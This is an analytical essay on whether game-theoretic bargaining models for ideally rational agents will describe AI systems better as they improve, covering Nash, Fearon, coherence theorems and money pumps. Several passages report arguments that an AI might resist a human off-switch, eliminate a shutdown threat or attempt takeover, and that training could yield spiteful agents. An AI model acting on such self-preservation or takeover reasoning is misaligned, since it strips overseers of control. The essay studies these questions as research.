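# Does bargaining theory for ideally rational agents describe AI systems better as they grow more capable?

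## What bargaining theory assumes about the parties

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Economists apply it to wages and trade, and political scientists apply it to war. Researchers who worry about conflict between advanced AI systems also use it. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) relies on the political scientists' models to ask how powerful AI systems might end up in fights that leave all of them worse off. Clifton also warns that AI systems or their operators "will not necessarily be well-modeled as rational agents".

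Most bargaining theory assumes ideally rational parties, who maximise expected utility, update their beliefs correctly, and reason without error, delay or effort. No human negotiator fits this description, and people disagree about whether AI systems will fit it as they grow more capable. Their disagreement is about what exactly the theory requires of the parties.

A small example shows most of what bargaining theory assumes about the parties. Two parties, A and B, both want a prize worth 100. They can divide it however they like, or they can fight. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10 whoever wins.

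### Putting a number on a fight

Each party needs a common measure to compare a sure share of the prize with a gamble on all of it. One such measure is expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by the probability the party gives each. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists the conditions a person's preferences must meet for such a measure to exist. The person can rank any two prospects, including gambles, or consider them equally good. The ranking is transitive, so someone who prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to a book also prefers the car to the book. For any three ranked prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Replacing a prospect in a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble equally good.

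Given these conditions, one can assign a number to every prospect so that preferred prospects get higher numbers and a gamble's number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theory gives no way to compare A's satisfaction with B's.

Suppose for simplicity that each side's utility is the amount it ends up with minus any costs. Then fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. This pair of payoffs is the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they reach no deal. Nash defined a bargaining problem as a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities the parties could reach by agreement. He also required the feasible set to be convex, meaning that it includes every point on the line between any two of its points,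 because the parties can always agree to choose between two deals by lottery and so get expected utilities in between.

Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, or 80 in total, while the prize is worth 100. A peaceful division therefore gives them 20 more to share. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to a fight.

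### Which split they should reach

Twenty units of surplus is a lot to disagree about. For years economists tended to think that nothing in the description of the problem could settle the division, and they left it to a vague notion of bargaining ability, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recount. Even von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, expected the parties' psychology to decide. Nash broke with this. Once he had the parties' preferences, he wanted a single answer with no psychology left over, and he got one by laying down conditions that any reasonable answer should meet:

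- No other feasible deal is better for both parties.
- If the problem looks the same from either side, both parties gain the same. Nash read this as equality of bargaining skill.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would still choose it after someone struck other, unchosen deals off the list.
- The answer does not depend on the arbitrary units in which one writes down each party's utility.

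Exactly one rule meets all four. Write u for a party's utility from a deal and d for its utility from disagreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible deal, at least as good as disagreement for both, that makes the product

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

as large as possible. In the example, if A receives x, the product is (x − 50)(70 − x). It peaks at x = 60, where each side gains 10 over fighting and the product is 100. A split of 65 to 35 gives 15 × 5 = 75, so it loses. With transferable money the rule always comes out this way: each side makes the same profit over its fallback.

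Nash's proof measures utilities as gains over disagreement and chooses units so that the feasible point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where gains sum to 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from that square. By the third, (1, 1) is also the choice from the original, smaller set.

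The conditions are the weak point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also gives a unique solution, but not the same one as Nash's. In a problem as even as the example, the choice hardly matters. The deals both sides prefer to fighting look the same from either side, so any efficient rule that treats the parties alike and depends only on those deals will give A 60. In lopsided problems the rules give different answers, and two agents could each follow a respectable rule and still ask for incompatible shares.

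### From conditions to actual haggling

The four conditions describe an outcome but not the negotiation that produces it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived his solution once from axioms and once from a model of the negotiation. The second derivation uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

His simplest negotiation is the demand game, in which both sides name a binding demand at the same moment. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. If not, the parties fall back on the disagreement point, which here means a fight. A asking for 60 and B for 40 is an equilibrium, but so is 55 and 45, and so is every other split that gives A between 50 and 70. Both sides asking for 90 is also an equilibrium, and a worse one, because it leads to a fight. A could avoid the fight only by lowering its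 demand to 10, but fighting is worth 50 to A, so A stands firm, and B reasons the same way. Equilibrium therefore does not rule out incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that cannot all be met. Nor does it settle which equilibrium the parties will play, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. Nash addressed this problem by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that offer any chance of agreement converge on his solution.

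In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed a more natural model. A makes an offer, B either accepts it or refuses and can then make a counter-offer, and so on with no fixed end. In the version closest to the example, each refusal carries some probability p that the talks break down for good and fighting starts. The model also uses a stricter standard for threats than Nash equilibrium does, called subgame perfection, under which a threat counts only if the party would want to carry it out when the moment came.

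When p = 0.1, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has A open by asking for about 60.5, which leaves B about 39.5, and B accepts at once. If B refused, there would be a one-in-ten chance of a fight worth 30 to B and a nine-in-ten chance that B would make the next offer and keep about 40.5. The expected value of refusing is also about 39.5, so B gains nothing by it. In general, A's opening share is 50 + 20/(2 − p). At p = 0.01 it is about 60.05, and as p approaches zero, the advantage of moving first disappears and A's share approaches 60, the Nash solution.

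Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that this holds both when the risk of breakdown pushes the parties to settle and when impatience does, provided that the modeller picks the proper disagreement point. A's share of 60 is right if a fight starts when talks collapse by accident. But if a fight starts only when one side chooses to walk out, and the only other pressure is delay, which both sides dislike equally, the parties end up near 50–50, because neither side gains by leaving a share of 50 for a fight worth 50 or less to it. A then gets 10 less, even though the prize, the odds and the costs are the same. If one side minds delay less than the other, it gets more.

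The uniqueness result also depends on there being only two parties. Binmore and colleagues give an example, due to Avner Shaked, in which three fairly patient players take turns making proposals and every possible division is an equilibrium outcome.

B accepts 39.5 because of what it expects to get if it refuses. That expectation depends on what A would accept next, which depends on what A expects B to do after that. The argument therefore requires each party to be rational, to know that the other is rational, to know that the other knows this, and so on without end. This requirement, called common knowledge of rationality, is much stronger than the requirement that both parties be rational.

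### Why such parties would ever fight

According to the theory so far, A and B should never fight, because both know beforehand that a fight would destroy 20 that they could have shared, whoever wins. A fight is a costly conflict, an outcome that is worse for every party than some other available outcome. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made the occurrence of such conflicts the central puzzle about war. Fearon's general version of the example sets the prize at 1, A's chance of winning at p, and the two sides' costs at c_A and c_B. Both sides prefer any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, that range is 0.5 to 0.7.

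The result assumes only that there is a true probability that A would win, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side likes to gamble. If the sides dislike risk, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting is wider, and it would exist even if fighting cost nothing. Fearon concluded that several popular explanations of war explain nothing by themselves, including that each side expected to gain by fighting and that no world government stood in the way. An explanation also has to identify what stopped the sides from finding a deal that both preferred. He found three logically possible reasons why rational parties might fail to find one, and he thought two of them persuasive.

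The first is private information about a party's own strength, costs or resolve, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand but does not know B's cost of fighting. A gives a 60 per cent chance to the cost being 30, which makes fighting worth only 10 to B, and a 40 per cent chance to its being 10, as before. B will accept a demand of 70 in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept if its cost is 30 and fight if its cost is 10, so A gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average. Since this is more than 70, a rational A demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

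B can't convince A that its cost is 10 just by saying so, because a B with a cost of 30 would say the same thing, and A knows it. B has to do something that a weaker party would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, and such measures can themselves start the war. Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its untested army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

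Fearon thought it entirely plausible that two general staffs could study the same facts and reach different odds simply because war is complicated. He and excluded such disagreements from his account as cases of bounded rationality, relying on the game theorist John Harsanyi's claim that rational agents with the same information must hold the same beliefs. Robert Aumann later drew a sharper conclusion from Harsanyi's claim, that if agents' rationality is common knowledge, their disagreement about the odds cannot also be common knowledge.

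The second answer is that the parties may not be able to make a credible commitment, a binding promise or threat that the other party has reason to believe. Suppose that striking first helps. A wins with probability 0.75 if A attacks by surprise, but only 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These sum to 110, so no division of 100 gives both sides as much as they would expect from attacking first. Many divisions are still better for both than an open fight, but without an outside enforcer neither can rely on the other to keep to one.

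Shifts in power do similar damage. In Fearon's model of preventive war the parties divide a prize again in every period, a war settles the matter for good, and each side multiplies the value of the next period by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. If A's chance of winning will rise from p₁ to p₂, then B attacks right away whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9, with δ = 0.9 and B's cost at 0.1, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.001, so B attacks. B foresees the poor deals it will have to accept once A is stronger, and A cannot bind itself to offer better ones. This happens even though neither side hides information or misjudges anything.

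The third answer is that the stakes may be indivisible. If one side must get the whole prize, the other gets nothing, which is worse than the 50 (for A) or 30 (for B) it could expect from fighting. Fearon found this the least convincing of the three answers, because parties can usually add side payments, link the issue to others, take turns, or draw lots. Clifton relays one such remedy from the literature on war, which might suit AI systems. Both sides agree on a trusted simulator of the conflict, run it once, and give the simulated winner the prize. Before the simulation is run, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, 10 more each than a real fight. The scheme only works if the parties can commit to the result, because the loser must walk away with nothing when a real fight would still be worth something to it.

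### The idealisations

Nash was open about how much he was idealising. His two individuals are "highly rational", compare their own desires accurately, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences in full. Models of war with private information drop the full knowledge of preferences and keep most of the rest. What the standard results ask of the parties comes to this:

- Consistent preferences. Each party ranks all outcomes and all gambles over them, and keeps to that ranking however someone words the choice. If B would take 35 over a fight on one description and refuse it on another, B's fallback is not 30 or any other single number, and there is no disagreement point to calculate from. (Some writers appeal to coherence theorems to argue that any capable agent must have preferences of this kind.)
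- Correct beliefs. A party may lack information, but it draws the right conclusions from what it has. A and B can hold different odds only because they have seen different evidence.
- Unlimited reasoning. Each party works through what would happen after every possible refusal, at no cost and without slips. An agent that can look only two offers ahead has to guess what comes after that, and its opening demand will depend on the guess.
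- Mutual knowledge of all of the above. A leaves B 39.5 because A is certain that B will take it. If A suspects that B is stubborn, or bad at arithmetic, A faces a different problem and may make a different offer, even if the suspicion is false and both of them are in fact ideal.

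## The argument that the theory will fit better as AI improves

Human negotiators fall short of every one of these requirements, and economists have mostly accepted this. The convergence argument is that engineers might build AI agents that meet them. A theory about perfect reasoners could then describe AI systems better than it has ever described people, and it would become more accurate as the systems improved. Economists and computer scientists have made similar arguments for thirty years, usually with conditions.

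### Machina economicus

The computer scientist Michael Wellman (1995) observed in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* that economists and AI researchers explain behaviour in the same way. Both assume an agent has beliefs, goals and a set of available actions, and predict that it will choose the action that best serves its goals given its beliefs. An agent that is rational in this sense can believe and want anything, as long as its beliefs, goals and actions are consistent with each other.

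Wellman took part of this from the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who had proposed that an agent will choose an action if it knows that the action leads to one of its goals. Wellman thought this rule too crude, because an agent's possible actions usually serve several goals to different degrees, so it has to make trade-offs. Economists also assume that people are rational, while AI researchers try to build rational machines, or, in Wellman's words, to make rationality "an operationally viable approximation". An economist whose rational model fails to describe a person has a problem with the model, but an engineer whose model fails to describe a machine may decide to fix the machine.

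Twenty years later, in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) named the hoped-for agent *machina economicus*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics. They wrote that if AI researchers succeed in building such an agent, or at least come close enough for it to be useful to think about AIs as rational, economists' theories about how to design markets and other rules "may prove more relevant for artificial agents than human agents". This claim is conditional and tentative, and it compares AIs only with people. An AI system could respect the assumptions of rationality much better than people do and still be a long way from satisfying them.

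David Parkes was more definite about the limits in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview that Harvard's engineering school published the same day as the article. His best example of a perfectly rational machine was a poker program. Researchers had effectively solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a restricted two-player version of poker, but only after decades of work. Parkes said that in many complex real-world settings, perfect rationality is out of reach and "will almost surely remain so". He thought that *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories.

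### What researchers on conflict have claimed

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, Clifton doubted that models of rational agents will always fit AI systems, because some systems will have humans in the loop and others may be black boxes produced by an evolutionary training process. Either kind may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that is hard to capture with a utility function. The agenda therefore has separate sections on learned systems, on how humans and AIs behave when they bargain with each other, and on agents with limited computing power. Clifton doesn't claim that these topics will stop mattering as AI improves.

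In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked why "rational and intelligent" actors would ever fight, and defined such actors as expected utility maximisers. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better.) This definition demands much less than standard bargaining models. An agent can maximise expected utility given its beliefs and still be wrong about what the other side will do, so the parties need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. The definition also leaves open the agents' decision theory, which determines, among other things, whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence about other agents' choices or considers only what its choice causes. Two near-identical agents may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they reason in the first way and defect if they reason in the second. According to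 the paper, the choice of decision theory may change how often agents fight, but it should leave the list of possible causes much the same.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) applied Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI. Goldstein considered only AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. The model stops applying to much stronger ones, because the stronger side loses less in a fight as the gap in power grows, and so has little reason to bargain. Between these extremes, Goldstein assumed that both sides would "by and large act rationally", but argued that there would still be a significant chance of war. One possible dispute is over whether humans may keep an off-switch. An AI system that lets them keep it becomes weaker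 and can expect worse deals afterwards, so the concession itself produces the kind of shift in power that leads to war in Fearon's model.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, gave the case for applying standard economic models to AI agents and then explained why they did not fully accept it. Developers build AI agents to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, which is also how economists describe an agent. Some experiments had found that language models make choices consistent with expected utility maximisation. Language models' training data also includes economics textbooks.

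Hadfield and Koh trace the trouble to how developers now make these systems. Early AI programs had goals that a person could read. A present-day agent starts as a network that learns to predict the next word in a text. Developers then train it further, for example towards answers that human evaluators would rate highly, and often add hidden instructions when they deploy it. No reward can specify everything the developer wants, just as no contract can cover everything an employer wants. The result is an optimiser, but Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a language model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. It did so, but it also advised a user with marital troubles to consider hiring an assassin, which it had not done before the fine-tuning. We can know that a system is good at reaching goals without knowing what its goals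 are or whether they will be the same in the next setting.

### The argument in five steps

None of these works makes the whole convergence argument, but most of its parts appear in one or another of them. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. As AI systems become more capable, they lose the inconsistencies that other parties could exploit.
2. Agents that can examine and change themselves remove many of the inconsistencies that remain.
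3. The end point of this process is the kind of agent that bargaining theory describes.
4. An agent close to that end point behaves almost as an agent at the end point would.
5. AI systems get that close by the time conflicts between them are dangerous.

Competition is the reason to expect capable agents to lose exploitable inconsistencies. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each trade and end up where it started, and its developers or rivals will notice. But competition removes only the inconsistencies that somebody exploits or that training penalises. If many others remain, a system could be very good at engineering and persuasion and still lack the single fallback value that the theory requires.

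Training can correct only the behaviour that comes up in training, and a confrontation over enormous stakes may never have come up. An agent might be consistent in the thousands of small deals it has practised but erratic in a confrontation that could start a war. The argument therefore needs something like self-examination, through which the agent would correct inconsistencies that training missed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro is the best-known source of the idea that a self-improving system would make its own preferences more consistent.

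Even if agents do make themselves more consistent, they may not come to match the theory's description. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an advanced AI might change what it wants in order to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively. Its preferences would then have to be partly visible to others, and they would depend on how others treated it.

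In the running example, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and the Nash solution gives A 60 and B 40. Suppose B alters itself to enjoy the harm that a fight does to A, so that fighting is worth 45 to it, and lets A check the alteration. The Nash solution now gives A 52.5 and B 47.5, so B has gained 7.5 by becoming spiteful. But if A has meanwhile made the same kind of change and values a fight at 65, they would need at least 110 between them to avoid a fight. There is only 100 to share, so they fight. By their original values, the fight leaves each of them 10 worse off than the original deal.

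A theorist can model this by adding an earlier round in which the parties choose their preferences. Hadfield and Koh sketched such a game, in which people choose the preferences of the AI agents that bargain for them, and warned that it could become a race to the bottom. The mathematics still applies, but a prediction that treats the original preferences as fixed would be wrong.

The assumption of unlimited reasoning is also a problem. As AI improves, an agent reasons better, but so does the opponent it has to reason about. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggested that a very complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that outsiders could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. If so, the amount of reasoning an agent needs may grow as fast as the amount it can do.

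The fourth premise is less safe than it sounds, because small errors often have large effects in games. In the earlier case, A doesn't know whether fighting costs B 10 or 30, and must choose between a safe demand of 70 and a risky one of 90. The risky demand is better only if A thinks the higher cost is more likely than not. If the correct probability of the higher cost, given A's evidence, is 0.49, an ideal A demands 70 and there is no war. An A that believes the probability is 0.51 demands 90, and the chance of war rises from zero to 51 per cent.

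This mistake lowers A's expected payoff from 70 to 69.6, so training that rewards A for its results would do very little to correct it. If many real conflicts are like this one, an agent can be very close to ideal by any ordinary measure and still start wars that an ideal agent would avoid.

The last premise is about timing. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni described a slow transition in which early AGIs can start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other's workings, design trustworthy successors or reflect well enough on their own thinking to see a conflict coming. Such systems might be little better than humans at overcoming the obstacles to a deal. The worst conflicts could be over before any agents close to the ideal arrive.

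In conflicts between AI and humans, the AI side would have even less time to become nearly ideal, because on Goldstein's account the bargaining model applies only while the two sides have roughly comparable power. The human side isn't becoming more ideal. Goldstein expected some human leaders to put their chance of victory at 1 because they cannot imagine an AI system as a party to negotiations, and he admitted that the bargaining model is hard to apply to such people. He also thought that humans and AI systems might estimate different odds because they analyse the same data differently. Fearon excluded such disagreement from his account as a failure of full rationality, so part of Goldstein's case for expecting war depends on the parties being non-ideal.

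### Prediction, advice and warning

How much of this argument a researcher needs depends on what the theory is for.

Prediction is the most demanding use of the theory. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), a recent example, models an AI system that values each time step at about 0.99 times the one before and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step. It concludes that such a system has a strong incentive to eliminate the threat of shutdown. For example, if the system gains one unit of utility per step, its future is worth 100 units without the risk of shutdown and only about 50 with it. The paper then adds a rational human policymaker. If the AI system would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, the policymaker foresees the attempt and acts first, and no stable cooperation is possible.

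Reading this as a forecast means assuming that the AI system will have something like a fixed discount factor and one stable set of goals, that it will act on them even in unfamiliar situations, and that the human will reason just as well. All of these assumptions must be at least approximately true, and the one about the human is an extra assumption that no amount of progress in AI will justify.

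Advice can be useful even if AI systems never become ideal by themselves. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni proposed an "overseer's manual" to advise the people who supervise an AI system on what kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in it. An agent that already reasoned perfectly would not need such a manual. Good advice depends on whom the agent will meet. Suppose that B will never take less than 45. If A follows the textbook and insists on 60, it ends up in a fight worth 50 to it, when it could have had 55. Advice that works against any opponent is harder to find. Researchers are looking for it in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

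The theory can also serve as a warning that some problems won't go away just because AI systems get smarter. The opposite view is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* credits Allan Dafoe, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, with naming this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". If it were true, work on preventing conflict between AI systems might be wasted, because they would prevent it themselves.

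One realistic kind of situation in which ideal bargainers would still fight is enough to show that capability doesn't guarantee peace. Incompatible commitments are a candidate, since even an agent that can make perfectly credible promises may have to make them before it knows what the other side has promised. For this argument to work, the theory must be right about what ideal bargainers would do, and the bargainers in the model must have every ability that is supposed to help real ones avoid conflict. If they cannot show each other their source code, for example, we cannot use the model to draw conclusions about agents that can. The argument doesn't require showing that AI systems will get close to the ideal, or when, or that near-ideal agents behave like ideal ones.

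The warning doesn't show that real AI systems will fight, because less rational agents are sometimes more peaceful. For example, if A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B has the higher cost, an ideal A would demand 90, but a timid A would demand 70 and there would be no war. Learned agents might pick up timidity, or a habit of splitting things evenly, from the people whose writing they learn from. So the theory can refute the claim that capability is enough for peace, but estimating how likely war is requires predicting how real systems will behave, and that prediction needs the premises again. Goldstein calls his assumption of rationality a "worst-case scenario" and warns that war could come even if both sides play their best strategies, but he also forecasts that war is relatively likely.

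### Do findings about present models expire?

People who call the theory future-proof think that it will last and that the results of experiments on today's models will not. The claim about experiments needs its own defence.

The argument has some merit. Hadfield and Koh warned that what researchers know about current agents may not hold for the next generation. One example in their chapter is a test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, on which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33 per cent better than guessing. Developers have since replaced that model many times, and its score is very weak evidence of how its successors would do. Hadfield and Koh therefore concentrated on features of AI agents that don't depend on the details of their design, such as the ability to condition their play on each other's source code.

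But some findings concern how training shapes behaviour rather than how a model scores. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni pointed out that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by harming an opponent even if it also does itself some harm, so this selection may produce spiteful agents. Evolutionary game theorists have studied the same pressure in models of natural selection. If experiments confirmed this effect in language models, the result would stay useful as long as developers trained agents by competition, however capable the agents became.

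The Center on Long-Term Risk does both conceptual and empirical research, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The conceptual work is on safe Pareto improvements and descends from the 2020 agenda. The empirical work is on "model personas", bundles of traits such as spitefulness and sadism in language models, which the Center studies to learn how a model's tendencies will carry over to unfamiliar situations. The empirical work makes sense only if some of what researchers learn from present models will apply to later ones.

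Even if findings about present models go out of date quickly, that is no evidence that the theory will describe later models better. Models could change a great deal from year to year without becoming more like ideal bargainers, and the theory would then fit no better than before. The loss of the old findings favours the theory only if models change in the direction of the ideal, which is what the first two premises were supposed to establish.

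Parts of the theory could also stop applying as AI improves. Many of its most pessimistic results depend on the parties being unable to commit to a bargain, as when A and B would each rather attack by surprise than trust the other to keep it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni described how AGIs might get around this by jointly building a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty. If A and B could do that, the proof that they cannot trust each other's promises would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to them.

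## Whether capable agents must have consistent preferences

The first premise of the convergence argument is that AI systems lose exploitable inconsistencies as they become more capable. People who defend it usually start from a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one. Its four axioms are close relatives of the conditions that Nash listed for measuring utility:

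- Completeness. The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity. The ranking is transitive, as Nash also required.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise, for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

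An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising expected utility. But the theorem doesn't imply that any real agent meets the axioms, or that an agent will suffer for breaking them. People use money pumps to argue for those claims.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with X and 10 in cash. A trader offers Z in exchange for X and a fee of 1, and the agent accepts. It then pays 1 to swap Z for Y, and another 1 to swap Y for X. It has X again but only 7 in cash, and the trader can start over. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, refusing every trade would have left it with X and all 10 in cash.

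A capable agent could presumably foresee this. If it knows all three offers in advance, and that a refusal ends the trading, it can reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means finishing with X and 7. It would rather stop at Z and 9. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and finishes with something it prefers to what it had at the start.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes a pump that works even against an agent with foresight. The agent starts with X and 10 in cash. The trader first asks for a payment of 1 to let the agent keep X and leave. If the agent refuses, the trader offers Y in exchange for X at no charge, and if it refuses that too, Z in exchange for X at no charge. The agent knows it would accept Z at the last step, so at the middle step it is choosing between Y and Z, and it would take Y.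 At the first step it is therefore choosing between X with 9 in cash and Y with 10, and it pays. If it had refused all three offers, it would still have X and 10. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the agent is paying to protect itself from its own later choices.

### From avoiding losses to expected utility

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky generalised from cases like these in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that if we can't describe an agent's choices as maximising expected utility, the agent must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the reference site for which he wrote the essay, presents this only as the sort of theorem that might be provable.

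In one of Yudkowsky's examples, which has no explicit circle, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed price of oranges in apples is consistent with all her trades. If she had stuck to any such price, she could not have ended up with less of one fruit and no more of the other.

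In a second example, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference means that u($1m) is greater than 0.9 × u($5m), and the second means that it is less. These preferences violate Independence, since each option in the second pair is a coin flip for the chance to get the matching option in the first.

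To exploit someone with these preferences, Yudkowsky sets a switch to the $1 million option and announces a coin flip. The person gets whatever the switch is set to if the coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. Before the flip, they pay a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another cent to move it back, so they have spent two cents and the switch is where it started.

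The argument about AI then goes as follows. An agent that we can't describe as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, so we will be able to describe them as expected utility maximisers.

Yudkowsky qualified this, admitting that his demonstrations were not proofs and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he suggested that if a powerful AI were still going in circles somewhere, humans probably wouldn't be able to see where, so from our point of view it might as well be coherent. This is a reasonable defence when the question is how an AI will look to us, but it is less useful for conflicts between AI systems, because a rival of similar ability may well find the circles that we can't.

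### What if any behaviour is coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion is nearly empty even if it is true. Whatever an agent does over its whole existence, it maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

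Even the agent that paid 3 to get back to X passes this test, if it likes swapping things. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts, gives a more familiar example. A traveller pays an airline to fly her somewhere and back. She ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped her.

Fernandez considered Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Grace also held that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that this pressure can only act on agents whose choices may thwart their own preferences. An agent that wants territory and keeps trading it away for nothing has a reason to change, but an agent that wants only to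 have lived exactly the life it lived has no such reason, because any choice it makes satisfies that preference.

If we assume that AI systems care about things like money, territory and survival, coherence does rule out a lot of behaviour. But much of the prediction then comes from that assumption, which needs separate evidence. In the running example, we worked out that B would accept anything above 30 by assuming that B cares only about its share and its costs. If B also cares about how it is treated, it might accept 35 after a polite offer and refuse 45 after a threat. Those choices can be coherent, but the standard calculation would wrongly predict that B accepts the 45.

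### Agents that can't compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, challenged an earlier step in the inference. The argument needs a theorem stating that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite and found none that states this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only its beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought was the real argument, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

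Thornley mainly challenges Completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or values them equally. He imagines choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you valued them exactly equally, you would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. Many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with any such gap can't be an expected utility maximiser, because no single number for the album could fit the agent's preferences.

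Suppose an AI agent negotiates for a firm in a patent dispute. The firm can take either cash or a licence to keep using the design, and the agent has no preference between the licence and any sum from 80 to 150. The other side first offers 100 in cash, then suggests the licence instead, and the agent agrees. The other side then offers 99 to take the licence back. The agent has no preference between those either, so it might agree again and end up with 99 when it could have had 100.

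The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down. Under Thornley's rule, it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. After giving up 100, the agent therefore refuses 99 and keeps the licence. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred 99 to the licence.

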